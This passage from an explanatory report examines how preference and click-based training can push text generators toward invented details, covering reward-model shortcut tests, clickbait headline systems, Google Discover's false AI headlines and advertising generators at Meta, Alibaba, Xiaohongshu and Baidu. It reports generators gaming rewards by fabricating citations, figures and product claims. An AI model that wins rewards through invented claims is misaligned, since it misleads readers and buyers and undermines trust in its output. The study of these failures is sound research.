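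A reward could favour invented references by counting them. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, built a simple scoring model that used only surface features of citations, such as their number and format, and not whether the cited works existed. It scored a fully tuned chat model's output higher than that of its pretrained version in 86% of pairs. When both texts had the same number of citations, this difference almost vanished, with 856 of 904 pairs tied. Because Naboulsi made the scorer for this experiment, the result shows only what a careless reward could favour, and companies' reward models may behave differently.

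Naboulsi also tracked fabrication through the stages of training. On questions about obscure publications and court cases, the estimated chance that an answer contained a fabricated citation rose from about 5% in pretrained models to 57% after the last stage. The pretrained models rarely cited anything, which partly explains their low rate. Most of the rise happened by the end of SFT, before any preference training, and Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is a possible but unproven explanation.

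### Spotting subtle errors

A preference for details would matter less if reward models could recognise false ones. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether they can, using 183 general questions. It pairs correct answers from GPT-4o with versions in which a model inserted factual errors, and people checked both. A reward model does better the more often it gives the correct version the higher score.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) mixes planted and natural errors. Its factuality section has 269 items in which models were told to make subtle mistakes and 213 that use only the models' ordinary answers. Each item has one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, so a reward model that guessed at random would be right 25% of the time.

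The researchers found that reward models had more trouble spotting natural mistakes than planted ones. Tests with planted errors may therefore make reward models look more reliable than they are in training, where they have to catch the generator's own mistakes. *RewardBench 2* also used GPT-4o to label the answers as accurate or inaccurate, so some of the hardest errors may be mislabeled.

### Testing for a shortcut before training

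A developer can look for a shortcut before training by changing one feature of a text and checking how the reward changes. Comparing existing texts with and without figures, for example, doesn't isolate the effect of the figures, since texts that have them may also be longer or better written.

Suppose the caption of the dumpling video gives no number. The developer writes two notifications that differ only in an added figure:

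- "Watch her fold dumplings at the market"
- "Watch her fold 60 dumplings at the market"

If the reward model scores a caption at 1.2 and the same caption with an invented figure at 1.5, the figure raised the score by 0.3. One pair is weak evidence, so the developer repeats the test on several hundred captions with different figures and averages the differences. The share of pairs in which the caption with the figure scores higher is also useful, but with only 100 pairs its margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

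A language model usually makes the edits to longer texts, and it may also improve the grammar or add a few words. To control for this, Bharadwaj and colleagues had the model rewrite each answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared only the two rewrites, so any general effect of rewriting should be present in both.

Scoring notifications with figures higher is not necessarily a fault, because true figures can be helpful. To test whether the reward model scores true figures above false ones, the developer needs more pairs, this time from captions that contain a number. If the caption mentions 60 dumplings, one notification gives the correct figure and the other changes it to 90. A reward model that scores both about equally, and also favours figures in general, will reward a generator for making them up. Kuaishou's reward model does not receive the caption,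 so it could compare the two figures only by how plausible they were.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also compared the scores with human preferences. This comparison works well for features such as length, but for invented figures the human judges would also need to see the caption.

We can also roughly forecast the possible effect of training with a KL penalty from the size of the advantage. With β = 0.1, an advantage of 0.3 would raise the share of notifications with an invented figure from 1% to about 17% at the optimum.

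Counterfactual tests find only the shortcuts that someone thinks to test for, and few people would have thought to test for "conduct". *RewardExplainer* (2026) automates part of the search. It generates possible explanations for a reward model's scores and keeps those that pass counterfactual tests. From 50 pairs of answers, it found six likely shortcuts in one reward model, including prestigious language and putting numbers on uncertainty.

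*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that most of the ten reward models it tested gave higher scores to more common words. Celebrities' names are more common than strangers' names, so reward models may also favor text that mentions famous people. It would be worth testing this by swapping a celebrity's name for a stranger's.

### Repairing the reward model

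Preference pairs used to detect a shortcut can also help remove it. Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add the feature to the worse answer. They then trained the reward models to prefer the unchanged better answer, using between 500 and 1,000 new pairs for each feature.

Disagreement with human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. It fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but only 3 for length, which could easily be chance. For lists and flattery it rose by about 4 or 5 points, also within the margin of error. The reward models had not originally favoured lists and flattery more than people did, so the training probably overcorrected. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

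Training against invented figures carries a similar risk of overcorrection. If the version with a figure loses in every new pair, the reward model may learn to penalize all figures, including true ones. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) proposes two kinds of pairs that could help avoid this. In one kind, the answers differ in real quality. In the other, they differ only in a surface feature, and the reward model learns to score them equally. For the dumpling notifications, a true figure would beat a false one, while "60" and "sixty" would tie.

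Other repairs avoid retraining the whole reward model. *BiasReducer* (2026) adjusts only the final layer, which turns the model's internal representation into a score, and chooses the adjustments for each new dataset. Across five reward models, it raised results on three benchmarks by averages of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) also developed a correction that needs little labelled data in *One Bias After Another*, but found that some biases resist such simple adjustments.

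Pang and colleagues discuss the more expensive remedy of continually collecting human labels on the generator's latest output. This directly addresses covariate shift because the reward model is trained on the new texts. It would help with invented facts only if the labellers checked them against the source.

A generator trained on a repaired reward model can still become less accurate and more confident. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model using GRPO and a penalty for long answers. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended general-knowledge questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's expressed confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

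Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty shifted optimisation pressure from length to confidence, because hedging takes extra words and reward models tend to favour confident answers. In this experiment the penalty, which was intended as a fix, made the model less accurate. The same training without it left accuracy and confidence unchanged.

A survey of 30 published studies on repairing reward models found none that reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than moved elsewhere. The same researchers proved that scores on a fixed set of texts cannot show which happened, even if the true quality of every text is known, because a newly trained generator will write different texts. They recommend using the repaired reward model for best-of-n selection or a short training run, with at least two different starting models, and measuring length, confidence, flattery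 and correctness in the results. For notifications and advertisements, developers would also need to count unsupported names and figures.

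## Attraction and accuracy in headlines and email subject lines

A headline has to attract people who have not read the article and tell them accurately what is in it. By 2019, three years before ChatGPT, researchers were training headline generators on predicted popularity. The small neural networks they used are now obsolete, but later work has mostly not filled a gap in their tests, which asked people whether the headlines were attractive but hardly ever whether they were true.

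### Two early systems

In *Clickbait?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) set out to generate sensational headlines in Chinese. They had no click data, so they trained a scorer to distinguish sensational headlines from plain ones. The sensational examples were Tencent News headlines with many comments, and the plain ones came from a summarisation model. On 100 headlines labelled by people, the scorer was right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

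This score was the reward for reinforcement learning. The scorer's only input was the headline, so it couldn't detect claims that the article didn't support. It was also easy to fool, giving 0.99996 out of 1 to the output "Ten design principles for wearable devices, this message message pity introduction".

As a safeguard, the researchers mixed reinforcement learning with imitation of real headlines, setting the proportions separately for each article. If the scorer gave the real headline 0.9, imitation got 90% of the weight and reinforcement learning 10%. If it gave the real headline 0.2, reinforcement learning got 80%. Most real headlines scored so low that reinforcement learning still got most of the weight and produced some unnatural phrases, so the researchers dropped every article whose headline scored below 0.1.

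This kept the headlines readable but does little to keep them accurate. The generator imitates real headlines most closely when they are sensational, so it will pick up any exaggeration in them.

Ten people then judged each headline for 50 articles. They called the trained generator's headlines sensational 60.8% of the time, compared with 42.6% for the same generator without this training and 57.8% for the real headlines. Fluency hardly changed, at 79.4% against 80%. The judges did not rate faithfulness, and the only check on content was ROUGE, which counts the words a headline shares with the real one. The ROUGE score fell very slightly, but an invented figure would barely affect it, since changing "5 billion" to "50 billion" alters one word.

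Xu and colleagues list "highlighting numbers" among the tricks their generator learned. The untrained version wrote that a Beijing investment fund was ready, while the trained one wrote of "a huge capital sum of 50 billion". The figure may be genuine, since the generator could copy words from the article, but readers can't check because the paper doesn't include the article.

It does print one article, about a faulty Nikon camera. The trained generator added "In Serious Trouble!" to an otherwise accurate headline. A version that had only imitated the more sensational headlines made a worse mistake, writing that Nikon had started an investigation when a Shanghai government department was investigating Nikon. One example can't show which method makes more errors, but it does show that imitation can also produce errors.

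Song, Shuai and colleagues (2020), in *Attractive or Faithful?*, put a form of faithfulness into the reward. Their system, PORL-HG, picked one sentence from a news article and rewrote it as a headline. The reward added a popularity score to the headline's ROUGE overlap with the journalist's headline. The popularity score came from a model trained on Daily Mail headlines to predict whether each had drawn more comments than the median, and the model was right 65% of the time. The system also favoured sentences on topics that had appeared in popular headlines for similar articles.

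PORL-HG's second safeguard was to start each headline from a sentence in the article. About 95% of the words in its headlines were copied from the article, compared with 97% for the baseline, which had no popularity reward.

In a survey of 73 people, participants chose PORL-HG's headline as the one they would click in 236 cases and the other system's in 138 (63% against 37%). The abstract gives 71%, which seems to be the relative margin, since 236 is 71% more than 138. The two systems were almost level on relevance, with 77 selections against 74.

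Relevance is a much easier standard to meet than faithfulness, though. Participants judged whether a headline was related to a summary of the article, and a headline with a wrong figure would still be related. For a story about luggage and handbags decorated with weapons, drugs and body parts, PORL-HG generated "Designers create naked women and abandoned babies into their ranges", which is on topic but can't be true.

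The popularity model classed 44% of PORL-HG's headlines as attractive, but only 25% of the journalists'. It also classed 33% of a basic generator's headlines as attractive, although they had very little in common with the journalists'. Since the model scored a failing generator above professional headline writers, it was probably responding to something other than attractiveness, a problem Song and colleagues don't discuss. The survey is better evidence that PORL-HG's headlines appealed to people.

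### Nextdoor's subject lines

Nextdoor had real click data and used it more cautiously. The company emails its users a single post from their neighbourhood, and for years it used the post's first few words as the subject line. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Nextdoor tried to write better subject lines with ChatGPT.

ChatGPT's first attempts did worse than the old method. For one post, the old method produced "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get", which cuts off before the petition's purpose is clear. ChatGPT wrote "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!", which drew only 56% as many clicks. The engineers thought the new line did worse because it looked like marketing, even though it was more informative.

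They then told ChatGPT to copy the most interesting phrase from the post without changing a character, to prevent hallucination and keep the author's voice. This did better than free writing but worse than the opening words.

Finally, Nextdoor trained a reward model on about 50,000 A/B comparisons between ChatGPT's subject lines and the posts' opening words. The model scored both options for each post, and Nextdoor sent the one with the higher score. This is best-of-n selection with two candidates, one of which a neighbour wrote. The table shows how each version compared with the post's opening words. It includes later tests on push notifications, which Nextdoor's engineers reported in *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024).

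| Text | Measure | Change from the author's opening words |
|---|---|---|
| Email, free writing | sessions | −6.5% |
| Email, extraction | sessions | −2.8% |
| Email, extraction or opening words, chosen by reward model | sessions | +1% |
| Push notification, extraction | open rate | −5.9% |
| Push notification, first-person wording | open rate | −7.3% |
| Push notification, question | open rate | −13.7% |

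The final email system also raised weekly active users by 0.4%. Its reward model identified the line users preferred only 67% of the time, so the gain is due in large part to its tendency to keep the author's words. When users preferred ChatGPT's line, the model selected it in only 37% of cases. Selecting from three or five ChatGPT lines raised the predicted reward but did not clearly improve results with real users, although Zeng and colleagues suspect noise in that test.

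In 60% of the training pairs, Nextdoor's users favoured the post author's own words over a machine-written line, which is the opposite of what worried Kuaishou. Nextdoor's engineers also fine-tuned a small generator on the winning lines, and it mostly learned to copy the beginning of the post. Of the lines that the reward model scored at least as high as the opening words, 72% were the opening words. What a generator learns from clicks therefore depends partly on the alternatives in its training data.

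Nextdoor did not publish a hallucination rate for any version. The case that extraction made the emails more accurate rests on how extraction works.

### What extraction prevents

If a subject line is an unbroken run of words copied from the post, it can't contain a name or number that the author didn't write, however strongly the reward model favours numbers. Nextdoor's prompt also banned people's names, which would have removed the shortcut of naming celebrities.

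Telling ChatGPT to copy a line from the post does not guarantee that it will. It often ignored the ten-word limit, so the engineers added code to cut long lines. They describe no similar code to check that the line appears in the post, though it would be easy to write a program that searches the post for the line and uses the post's opening words if it finds no match.

An excerpt copied word for word from a post can still be false, since neighbours post rumours. It can also mislead when the post is true. If somebody writes, "Police say nobody poisoned the dogs in Elm Park, and the vet blames a plant," the excerpt "poisoned the dogs in Elm Park" implies the opposite. Excerpting can also remove a claim's source or a condition that limits it.

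In its prompt, Nextdoor asked for subject lines that arouse curiosity and suggested cutting off a long phrase before its last part, as in "Yesterday, my son found a dog barking at ...". That example is harmless, but a 60-word post contains 555 excerpts of ten words or fewer, so a system that selects the most clickable one has many chances to pick one that misleads. Requiring whole sentences would prevent the dog-poisoning excerpt but make subject lines longer.

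Free writing can compress the post about the dogs into "Vet blames plant for dogs' deaths", which is clearer than any short excerpt. But it can also introduce mistakes, and here it added the dogs' deaths, which were not in the post.

### Restraining the style

More recent work tries to keep headlines engaging without letting them turn into clickbait. Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, leave the language model unchanged and adjust its choice of each word:

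score of a word = log probability + λ₁ × engagement − λ₂ × clickbait

Two small models score the partial headline, one for engagement and one for clickbait. To train them, the researchers had GPT-4o mini rewrite neutral Reuters headlines as clickbait, using tactics such as exaggerating or withholding details. The clickbait model distinguished the neutral headlines from the clickbait versions almost perfectly on held-out examples.

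The penalty is mild. With λ₂ set to 1, as in the published examples, even a word that raised the clickbait score from 0 to 1 would keep 37% of its probability relative to the alternatives.

The clickbait model is also poorly suited to detecting factual errors. GPT-4o mini wrote the clickbait versions under instructions to keep the original facts, so the model learned to recognise a style and had little chance to learn what a false claim looks like. The system also rewrites each headline without seeing the article, so it cannot check any new details.

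Aperstein and colleagues conclude that the penalty makes headlines more faithful, but they measured neither faithfulness nor human preference, and some of their examples suggest the opposite. One original headline was "Lockheed Martin wins $450 million Pentagon contract, statement says." Without the penalty, the model rewrote it as a question about what was behind the $450 million investment. With the penalty, it dropped the figure and wrote "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?" The original doesn't mention profit or concern about taxpayers.

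*Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) pairs engagement with a different restraint, a limit on political polarisation. Accurate headlines can also increase polarisation. *When Less Is Enough* (2026), a study of Bengali headlines, recommends editorial review and factuality checks before anyone deploys a headline generator.

### False headlines on large platforms

In late 2025, Google began testing AI-written headlines in Discover, the personalised feed of articles on Android phones. The technology site Android Authority collected several bad ones. "Steam Machine price revealed" appeared above an Ars Technica story that revealed no price. An article about the video game Baldur's Gate 3 became "BG3 players exploit children". The site 9to5Google found that its advice not to expect faster speeds from a new wireless charger had become "Qi2 slows older Pixels", which is false.

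Some of the headlines misled by leaving things out. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that Google had shortened one story to "AMD GPU tops Nvidia". The story was about one AMD graphics card outselling Nvidia's latest range at a German retailer. Each word of the headline has some basis in the story, but the headline omitted that the sales comparison came from a single retailer.

Google first called the headlines a small experiment. In January 2026 it made them a permanent feature, saying they performed well for "user satisfaction". The errors continued. *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026), from the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), cites the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban", which Discover attached to a PCMag article that reported the opposite.

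Google has not said how it trained the model, and none of these reports links the errors to preference training. Reward hacking is a possible explanation, since people waiting for the Steam Machine's price would tap on a headline that promised it, and a generator trained on taps might well learn to write one. "User satisfaction" was a reason for keeping the feature, but a company can judge a feature by a measure without training the generator on it.

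There are simpler possible explanations for these errors. Many of the headlines were only about four words long, which leaves little room for phrases like "at one German retailer" or "don't expect". A model can also misread an article, as may have happened with the drone ban. The press reports describe striking failures but don't count the accurate headlines, so they don't give an error rate. Only Google could compare the model's errors before and after tuning.

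In late 2024, Apple's iPhone summaries of news notifications wrongly attributed a story to the BBC. The summaries now carry a prominent red warning, as Pearl notes in *Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News* (2026). Summarising several notifications in one line is hard enough to cause such mistakes even when a model isn't rewarded for clicks.

Google has since given AI a larger role in Discover. In June 2026, Tobitt reported in *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic* (2026) that the feed appeared to be grouping related stories under a prominent AI summary. Google's advice to other publishers is stricter. By October, Google was telling websites to check AI-generated content, including titles, by hand before publishing it, according to *Google Tells Sites To Fact-Check AI Content Before Publishing* (Southern, 2026).

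## Advertising text and suggestions trained on clicks

Kuaishou kept reinforcement learning on clicks out of its live system, according to *PushGen*, but Meta, Alibaba, Xiaohongshu and Baidu have all trained text generators on recorded or predicted clicks and used them to write for real customers. An invented discount or warranty in an advertisement can cost buyers money, yet most papers on these systems report no count of false product claims.

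### Meta's AdLlama

Meta's Ads Manager has a tool that suggests variations of an advertiser's text. The first version, launched in November 2023, used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained to imitate rewritten advertisements. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* describes its successor, AdLlama, which Meta also trained on clicks.

The reward model learned from about 7 million preference pairs from advertisers who had written several texts for the same advertisement and let Meta test them. On pairs kept out of its training, the model picked the winner only about 57% of the time. Noise probably explains part of this. Meta required at least 2,000 showings of each text, and after 2,000 showings each, a text with a true click-through rate of 3.3% will be ahead of one with a rate of 3% only about 70% of the time.

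A reward model this weak can still be useful because it learns features that win slightly more often than they lose over millions of pairs, and exaggeration could be one of them.

Meta then used PPO with the usual KL penalty and an extra penalty for long texts, which the generator otherwise tended to produce. The reward rose reliably during training, but after a certain number of steps the text became irrelevant or repetitive. The researchers therefore had to choose a checkpoint, a version of the model saved partway through training. They monitored training with a second reward model, trained on a different part of the click data, and asked people to compare a small number of outputs.

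The second reward model helps because it is unlikely to share the first one's random errors. If the first model's score keeps rising while the second's falls, the generator is probably exploiting a quirk of the first. But both models learned from clicks, so they will share any preference in the clicks. If people click on advertisements with exact figures, both models will favour the kettle advertisement with the invented figure of 50,000 households. Human labellers can spot repetition by reading, but they would need the shop's records to spot the invented figure.

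Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks in early 2024 on 34,849 advertisers in the United States. About half got AdLlama, and the rest got an improved imitation model that was not trained on clicks. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296), at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 13%.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations (19.9 on average, compared with 16.8), but they did not create more advertisements. Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, so some of the extra clicks may have come from the system having more variations to choose from.

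Meta's researchers don't report how many false claims either model made. A model can get a higher click-through rate while inventing more details, fewer, or the same number, so the test doesn't show whether factual drift occurred. Their discussion of limitations covers creativity and following the advertiser's instructions, but not accuracy. Researchers who train sales-pitch generators on simulated customers have counted invented product details. Meta could similarly have given both models the same few hundred original texts and counted the details each one added.

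### Learning from noisy clicks at Alibaba

*CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes CTOP, a system that writes product titles for an Alibaba shopping platform. The researchers used DPO, partly because they thought their click data was too noisy to train a separate reward model.

Their first attempt failed for a similar reason. They tested machine-written titles against human-written ones, collected 50,000 pairs in which the machine's title had won, and trained a model on these pairs with ordinary DPO. In a new test, the trained model's titles beat the human ones for only 42.1% of products, compared with 41.0% for an untuned model.

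Chen and colleagues blame the small number of views behind many of the pairs. At a click-through rate of about 3%, a title with 100 views gets about three clicks, so one more click can decide which title wins. With that many views, a title with a true rate of 3.3% would beat one with a rate of 3% only about 55% of the time, excluding ties. Ordinary DPO treats a lucky win the same as any other. Because the training pairs included only machine-written titles that had won, lucky wins always counted in favour of machine-written titles.

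To check this explanation, the researchers trained separate models on products with few and many views, then tested them on reliable pairs. The model trained on products with at most 100 views ranked 52.3% of these pairs correctly, compared with 57.6% for the model trained on products with more than 500 views.

CTOP deals with the noise by giving each pair a weight in the DPO loss:

weight = gain × confidence

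The gain is the winning title's lead in click-through rate, divided by the largest lead for the same product and multiplied by 2.5. To measure confidence, Alibaba ran the same test on two parallel groups of users. A pair of titles gets a confidence of 1 if the machine-written title won in both groups and 0.5 otherwise.

Suppose two machine-written titles beat the human title for a toothbrush. One leads by 1 percentage point and wins in both groups, so its weight is 2.5. The other leads by 0.4 points but wins in only one group, so its weight is 0.4 × 2.5 × 0.5, or 0.5. Oddly, the formula gives a product's only winning title the maximum gain of 2.5, even if that title barely won.

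Chen and colleagues also improved the candidates by having a model imitate the style of successful titles for similar products. With these candidates and 500,000 pairs, ordinary DPO won for 56.0% of products. Adding the confidence weight raised this to 58.5%, and adding the gain raised it to 60.2%. Most of the improvement over the first attempt came from better candidates and more data; the weights contributed less. Across the platform's full traffic, CTOP raised click-through rates by 1.11% and revenue per thousand views by 1.02% compared with the human-written titles.

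The paper's only safeguard for accuracy is the prompt instruction "Do not fabricate any details", which lists price, promotion, shipping and endorsements as examples. Chen and colleagues don't report whether the model followed this instruction, and their training doesn't reward it for doing so. The weights make the click signal more reliable, but if offers of free gifts reliably attract clicks, the model will also learn more efficiently to make such offers.

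Some of the printed titles show that a model can emphasize a specific detail without inventing it. The human-written title for an electric cooking pot ended with "304 Stainless Interior" (304 is a grade of steel), and CTOP moved this to the front. Other titles are harder to judge. CTOP's title for a heated knee massager contains the phrase "Bonus Herbal Pads Included", which appears in neither the human-written title nor the weaker machine-written one printed beside it. The pads may well be in the product information, but the paper doesn't reproduce that information.

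### Adding other rewards to clicks

A click reward can also be combined with other rewards. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Quality*, describe DIVER, which writes sets of varied advertising headlines for Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social network also known as RedNote. They trained it with GRPO on the average of five rewards. One is a predicted click-through rate, another is meant to measure faithfulness to the advertisement's content, and the others cover variety, the number of headlines and the output format.

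DIVER raised click-through rates by 1.4% in a live test. Its average faithfulness score, from a separate model that estimates whether one text supports another, rose from 73.2 before reinforcement learning to 76.7 after it. Training without the faithfulness reward produced a score of 75.1, and training without the click reward produced 76.2.

There is no sign that training on clicks made this system's headlines less faithful. But the evidence is fairly weak, because clicks made up only a fifth of the reward, the differences are small, and an automatic score of this kind works better on plain statements than on questions or exclamations. It's unclear how strictly the faithfulness reward checked facts, since Wang and colleagues also describe its training labels as simply marking headlines as high-quality or not.

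*What to Edit Next* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides better measurements from a different kind of product. After a user creates an image, Alibaba's Qwen app suggests further edits, such as "make the hat red". A suggestion is inconsistent with the image if it requires something the image lacks, such as a hat, or asks for something already true, such as making a red hat red.

The researchers first fine-tuned a generator on suggestions that another model had written under human-reviewed rules. They then trained a reward model on users' clicks. This reward was "easy to exploit" when used alone, because the generator could write malformed, long or repetitive suggestions that still scored well. The researchers added rewards for format, length, variety and staying close to the fine-tuned model, and a final version also included a visual check.

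In the table, the changes in clicks and in the share of images that users kept come from a live test with millions of users and are relative to a version that relied on prompting alone.

| Training | Inconsistent suggestions | Clicks | Images kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 3.0% | +25.3% | +13.7% |
| Clicks and four other rewards | 3.7% | +33.5% | +7.5% |
| The same, plus the visual check | 0.9% | +32.7% | +16.3% |

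Training on clicks led people to click more but keep fewer of the resulting images. A company that looked only at clicks would have chosen the second version. The visual check lost hardly any of the clicks and more than doubled the gain in images kept.

The rise in inconsistency from 3.0% to 3.7% is less clear. It amounts to about 40 extra errors in roughly 5,700 suggestions, which is barely distinguishable from chance. The increase came from suggestions that asked for something already true, which rose from 2.3% to 3.0%. Suggestions that required something missing from the image stayed at about 0.7%.

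Zhang and colleagues capped the weight of the reward for variety because too high a weight can make the generator bring in unrelated objects just to make its suggestions look different.

Their reward model received the image as input but still didn't learn to recognise impossible edits. A version four times as large agreed with experts more often, 56.9% of the time instead of 51.5%, but was no better at ranking the worst suggestions, including impossible ones, below merely poor ones. This supports the argument that giving Kuaishou's reward model the video's caption would not be enough.

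The visual check uses a separate model, which first describes the image without seeing the suggestions, so that their wording can't influence the description. The model then lists the objects that each suggestion requires, searches the image again for each one, and separately checks whether the requested change has already been made. On a test set, this check caught 78.7% of the inconsistent suggestions and wrongly rejected 0.6% of the excellent ones. A simpler check, which judged the image and suggestion together, caught only 47.5% and wrongly rejected 22.2%.

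### Rewards for accurate product claims

Two systems from Baidu, the Chinese search company, reward accuracy in advertisements more directly. *RELATE* compares versions of one generator trained with different sets of rewards. One reward was a predicted conversion rate, the share of views that lead to a click and then to a result such as a purchase. Another, called semantic quality, covered correctness, relevance and avoidance of risky claims.

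With rewards for length and format alone, the semantic quality score was 0.881 after 150 training steps. Adding the conversion reward lowered it to 0.658, and adding a reward for variety lowered it to 0.621. Adding semantic quality to the training raised the score to 0.935 but reduced the predicted conversion rate from 0.32% to 0.18%.

This fall in the score is the strongest sign in these advertising papers that a commercial reward can make text worse in ways that may include its accuracy. The score also covers relevance and risky wording, so we can't tell how much of the fall was due to false claims. *EcomWriteBench* (2026), a set of tests for shopping-related writing, makes the general point that a single score cannot show which requirements a text satisfies. RELATE also measured semantic quality with the same rewards it used for training, so the recovery to 0.935 shows mainly that the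 generator learned to score well on those rewards.

*Interactor* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that writes longer descriptions for search advertisements and has run on Baidu's live system since May 2026. A language model checks the product claims in each draft, including every function, price, offer and brand name, against the advertiser's landing page, the page that opens when someone clicks the advertisement. If a draft fails, the checker returns the reasons and the generator writes another. Training rewards descriptions that pass this check, include useful knowledge and have a high predicted click-through rate.

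The accuracy reward seems large enough to matter. If the paper lists the weights in the same order as the rewards, passing the landing-page check adds 2 points, while raising the predicted click-through rate from 10% to 15% adds only 0.25. An attractive false claim would rarely increase the total reward, provided the checker detected it.

Wei and colleagues also applied the CTOP and DIVER methods to the same task. The table gives both the share of descriptions that passed the landing-page check and the click-through rate predicted by a separate model.

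| Method | Passed the check | Predicted click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted with rules and examples | 56.4% | 7.1% |
| CTOP | 63.4% | 7.8% |
| DIVER | 72.4% | 11.0% |
| Interactor's rewards, one draft only | 72.6% | 12.3% |
| Interactor | 87.2% | 12.4% |

More than a third of CTOP's descriptions failed, which is worrying because the CTOP paper includes no measure of accuracy. But this failure rate doesn't show that training on clicks caused the failures. Gemini, which wasn't trained on Baidu's clicks, failed even more often, and Wei and colleagues don't report how CTOP's starting model performed. CTOP was also designed for short titles, and longer descriptions offer more opportunities for error.

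Interactor's high pass rate depended on more than its rewards. A version that used the rewards but wrote only one draft did about as well as DIVER, and one that revised its drafts knowing only whether they had passed reached 70.6%. Most of the gain came from the written explanations. Between the second-to-last and last drafts, the pass rate rose from 79.8% to 87.2%, while the predicted click-through rate fell only from 12.5% to 12.4%.

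In one of the paper's examples, the first draft of an ad for a shop selling electric pianos promised free shipping. The landing page mentioned only door-to-door delivery, so the checker flagged the claim and the generator removed it. But both drafts also promised a limited-time discount, which doesn't appear in the landing page text printed in the paper. The checker missed this, even though its rules require evidence for every offer.

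The 87.2% accuracy figure may be too high. Wei and colleagues measured accuracy with a different language model from the checker used in training, but gave it the same instructions. During development, the checker's verdicts matched human judgements on just over 80% of 200 examples.

Other recent advertising systems vary in how much they check their output. *CommerceVibe* (2026) trains a model to design advertisements as web-page code, using both another model's preferences and rule-based checks for errors in the text and product. *LLM-Auction* (2025), which places advertisements inside chatbot answers and trains on predicted clicks, penalises formatting errors and too many advertisements. It mentions checking the truth of advertisers' claims only as a possible extension.

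### Approval by the advertiser

Meta has a safeguard that Kuaishou lacked, which is that audiences see AdLlama's suggestions only if the advertiser selects them. Advertisers can use up to five texts per advertisement, edit any of them or ignore the suggestions. The owner of the kettle shop knows that the claim about 50,000 households switching to the kettle is false and can quickly delete it.

This check draws on information unavailable to the reward model and the human raters. It works best for plain facts about a small business, such as opening hours or a discount. An employee at an agency that manages hundreds of products may not know whether a battery lasts 180 days. Even an owner who knows the facts may approve an exaggeration, since the owner also profits from the clicks.

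The 18.5% rise in variations shows that advertisers liked AdLlama's suggestions, but not why. They may have found the texts clearer or just more enticing. Meta doesn't report how often advertisers edited or rejected suggestions, or why, although their corrections to prices and product details would be a useful record of the model's mistakes.

Approval also lets through more errors if the generator starts making more of them. Suppose 5% of suggestions contain a false claim, and advertisers reject four out of five of these and accept everything else. About 1% of the published texts will be false. If click training raises the share of false suggestions to 20%, nearly 5% of the published texts will be false, even though the advertisers are just as careful. They may also become less careful if most of the suggestions are good.

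Meta's researchers propose weighting the click reward by the probability that an advertiser will select the text. This would bring some of the advertisers' knowledge into training, since a shop owner would usually reject an invented price. The weighting would also reward any exaggeration that advertisers are willing to publish.

Careful approval is harder when a system writes many texts. Xiaohongshu requires advertisers to approve DIVER's headlines before use, but the system generates 30 for each advertisement and matches them to different users. Wang and colleagues don't say whether advertisers read all 30. Chen and colleagues describe no approval step for CTOP's product titles.

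Baidu asks advertisers only for general permission to generate text and relies on an automatic filter to remove bad descriptions. In a test on more than 10,000 descriptions that people had marked as unsuitable, including some with exaggerated claims, the filter removed every one. But in health advertising, it deletes only 4.3% of the descriptions generated each day, while 14.1% of Interactor's test descriptions failed the landing-page check. For financial services, the figures are 2.7% and 7.7%. The landing-page check is strict and may reject some harmless wording, but the gap suggests that some unsupported claims still reach the public. Baidu can take down those that users or advertisers report.

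## Sales pitches, campaign messages and posts trained on simulated audiences

Most of the advertising papers report clicks but don't count false claims before and after training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) made this comparison for sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. A language model played the customers, voters and readers. They use "Moloch's bargain" to mean competitive success achieved by sacrificing alignment, which here includes truthfulness. Their results apply to real markets only if people reward the same things as the model.

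### Training on the votes of film characters

The generators were two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronics, campaign messages from candidates' biographies, and posts from CNN and Daily Mail articles, and were always instructed to stay faithful to the source. For each source, the generator wrote two texts. GPT-4o mini then played 20 characters, including Dorothy from The Wizard of Oz and a washed-up actor from the comedy Galaxy Quest. Each character commented on both texts and chose one. The prompts printed in the paper show the characters only the two texts, so they could not check claims against the source.

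El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, the generator learns to imitate the text that most characters chose and the reasoning it wrote before that text. Text feedback does the same and also trains the generator to predict the comments of all 20 characters. These comments may include reasons that a vote leaves out, such as that the customer liked the part about the material.

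Either way, the core of the method is best-of-2 selection followed by supervised fine-tuning on the winners. A single round applies fairly mild optimization pressure. Beirami and colleagues' bound implies that a model reproducing the winners exactly would beat its starting version at most two-thirds of the time.

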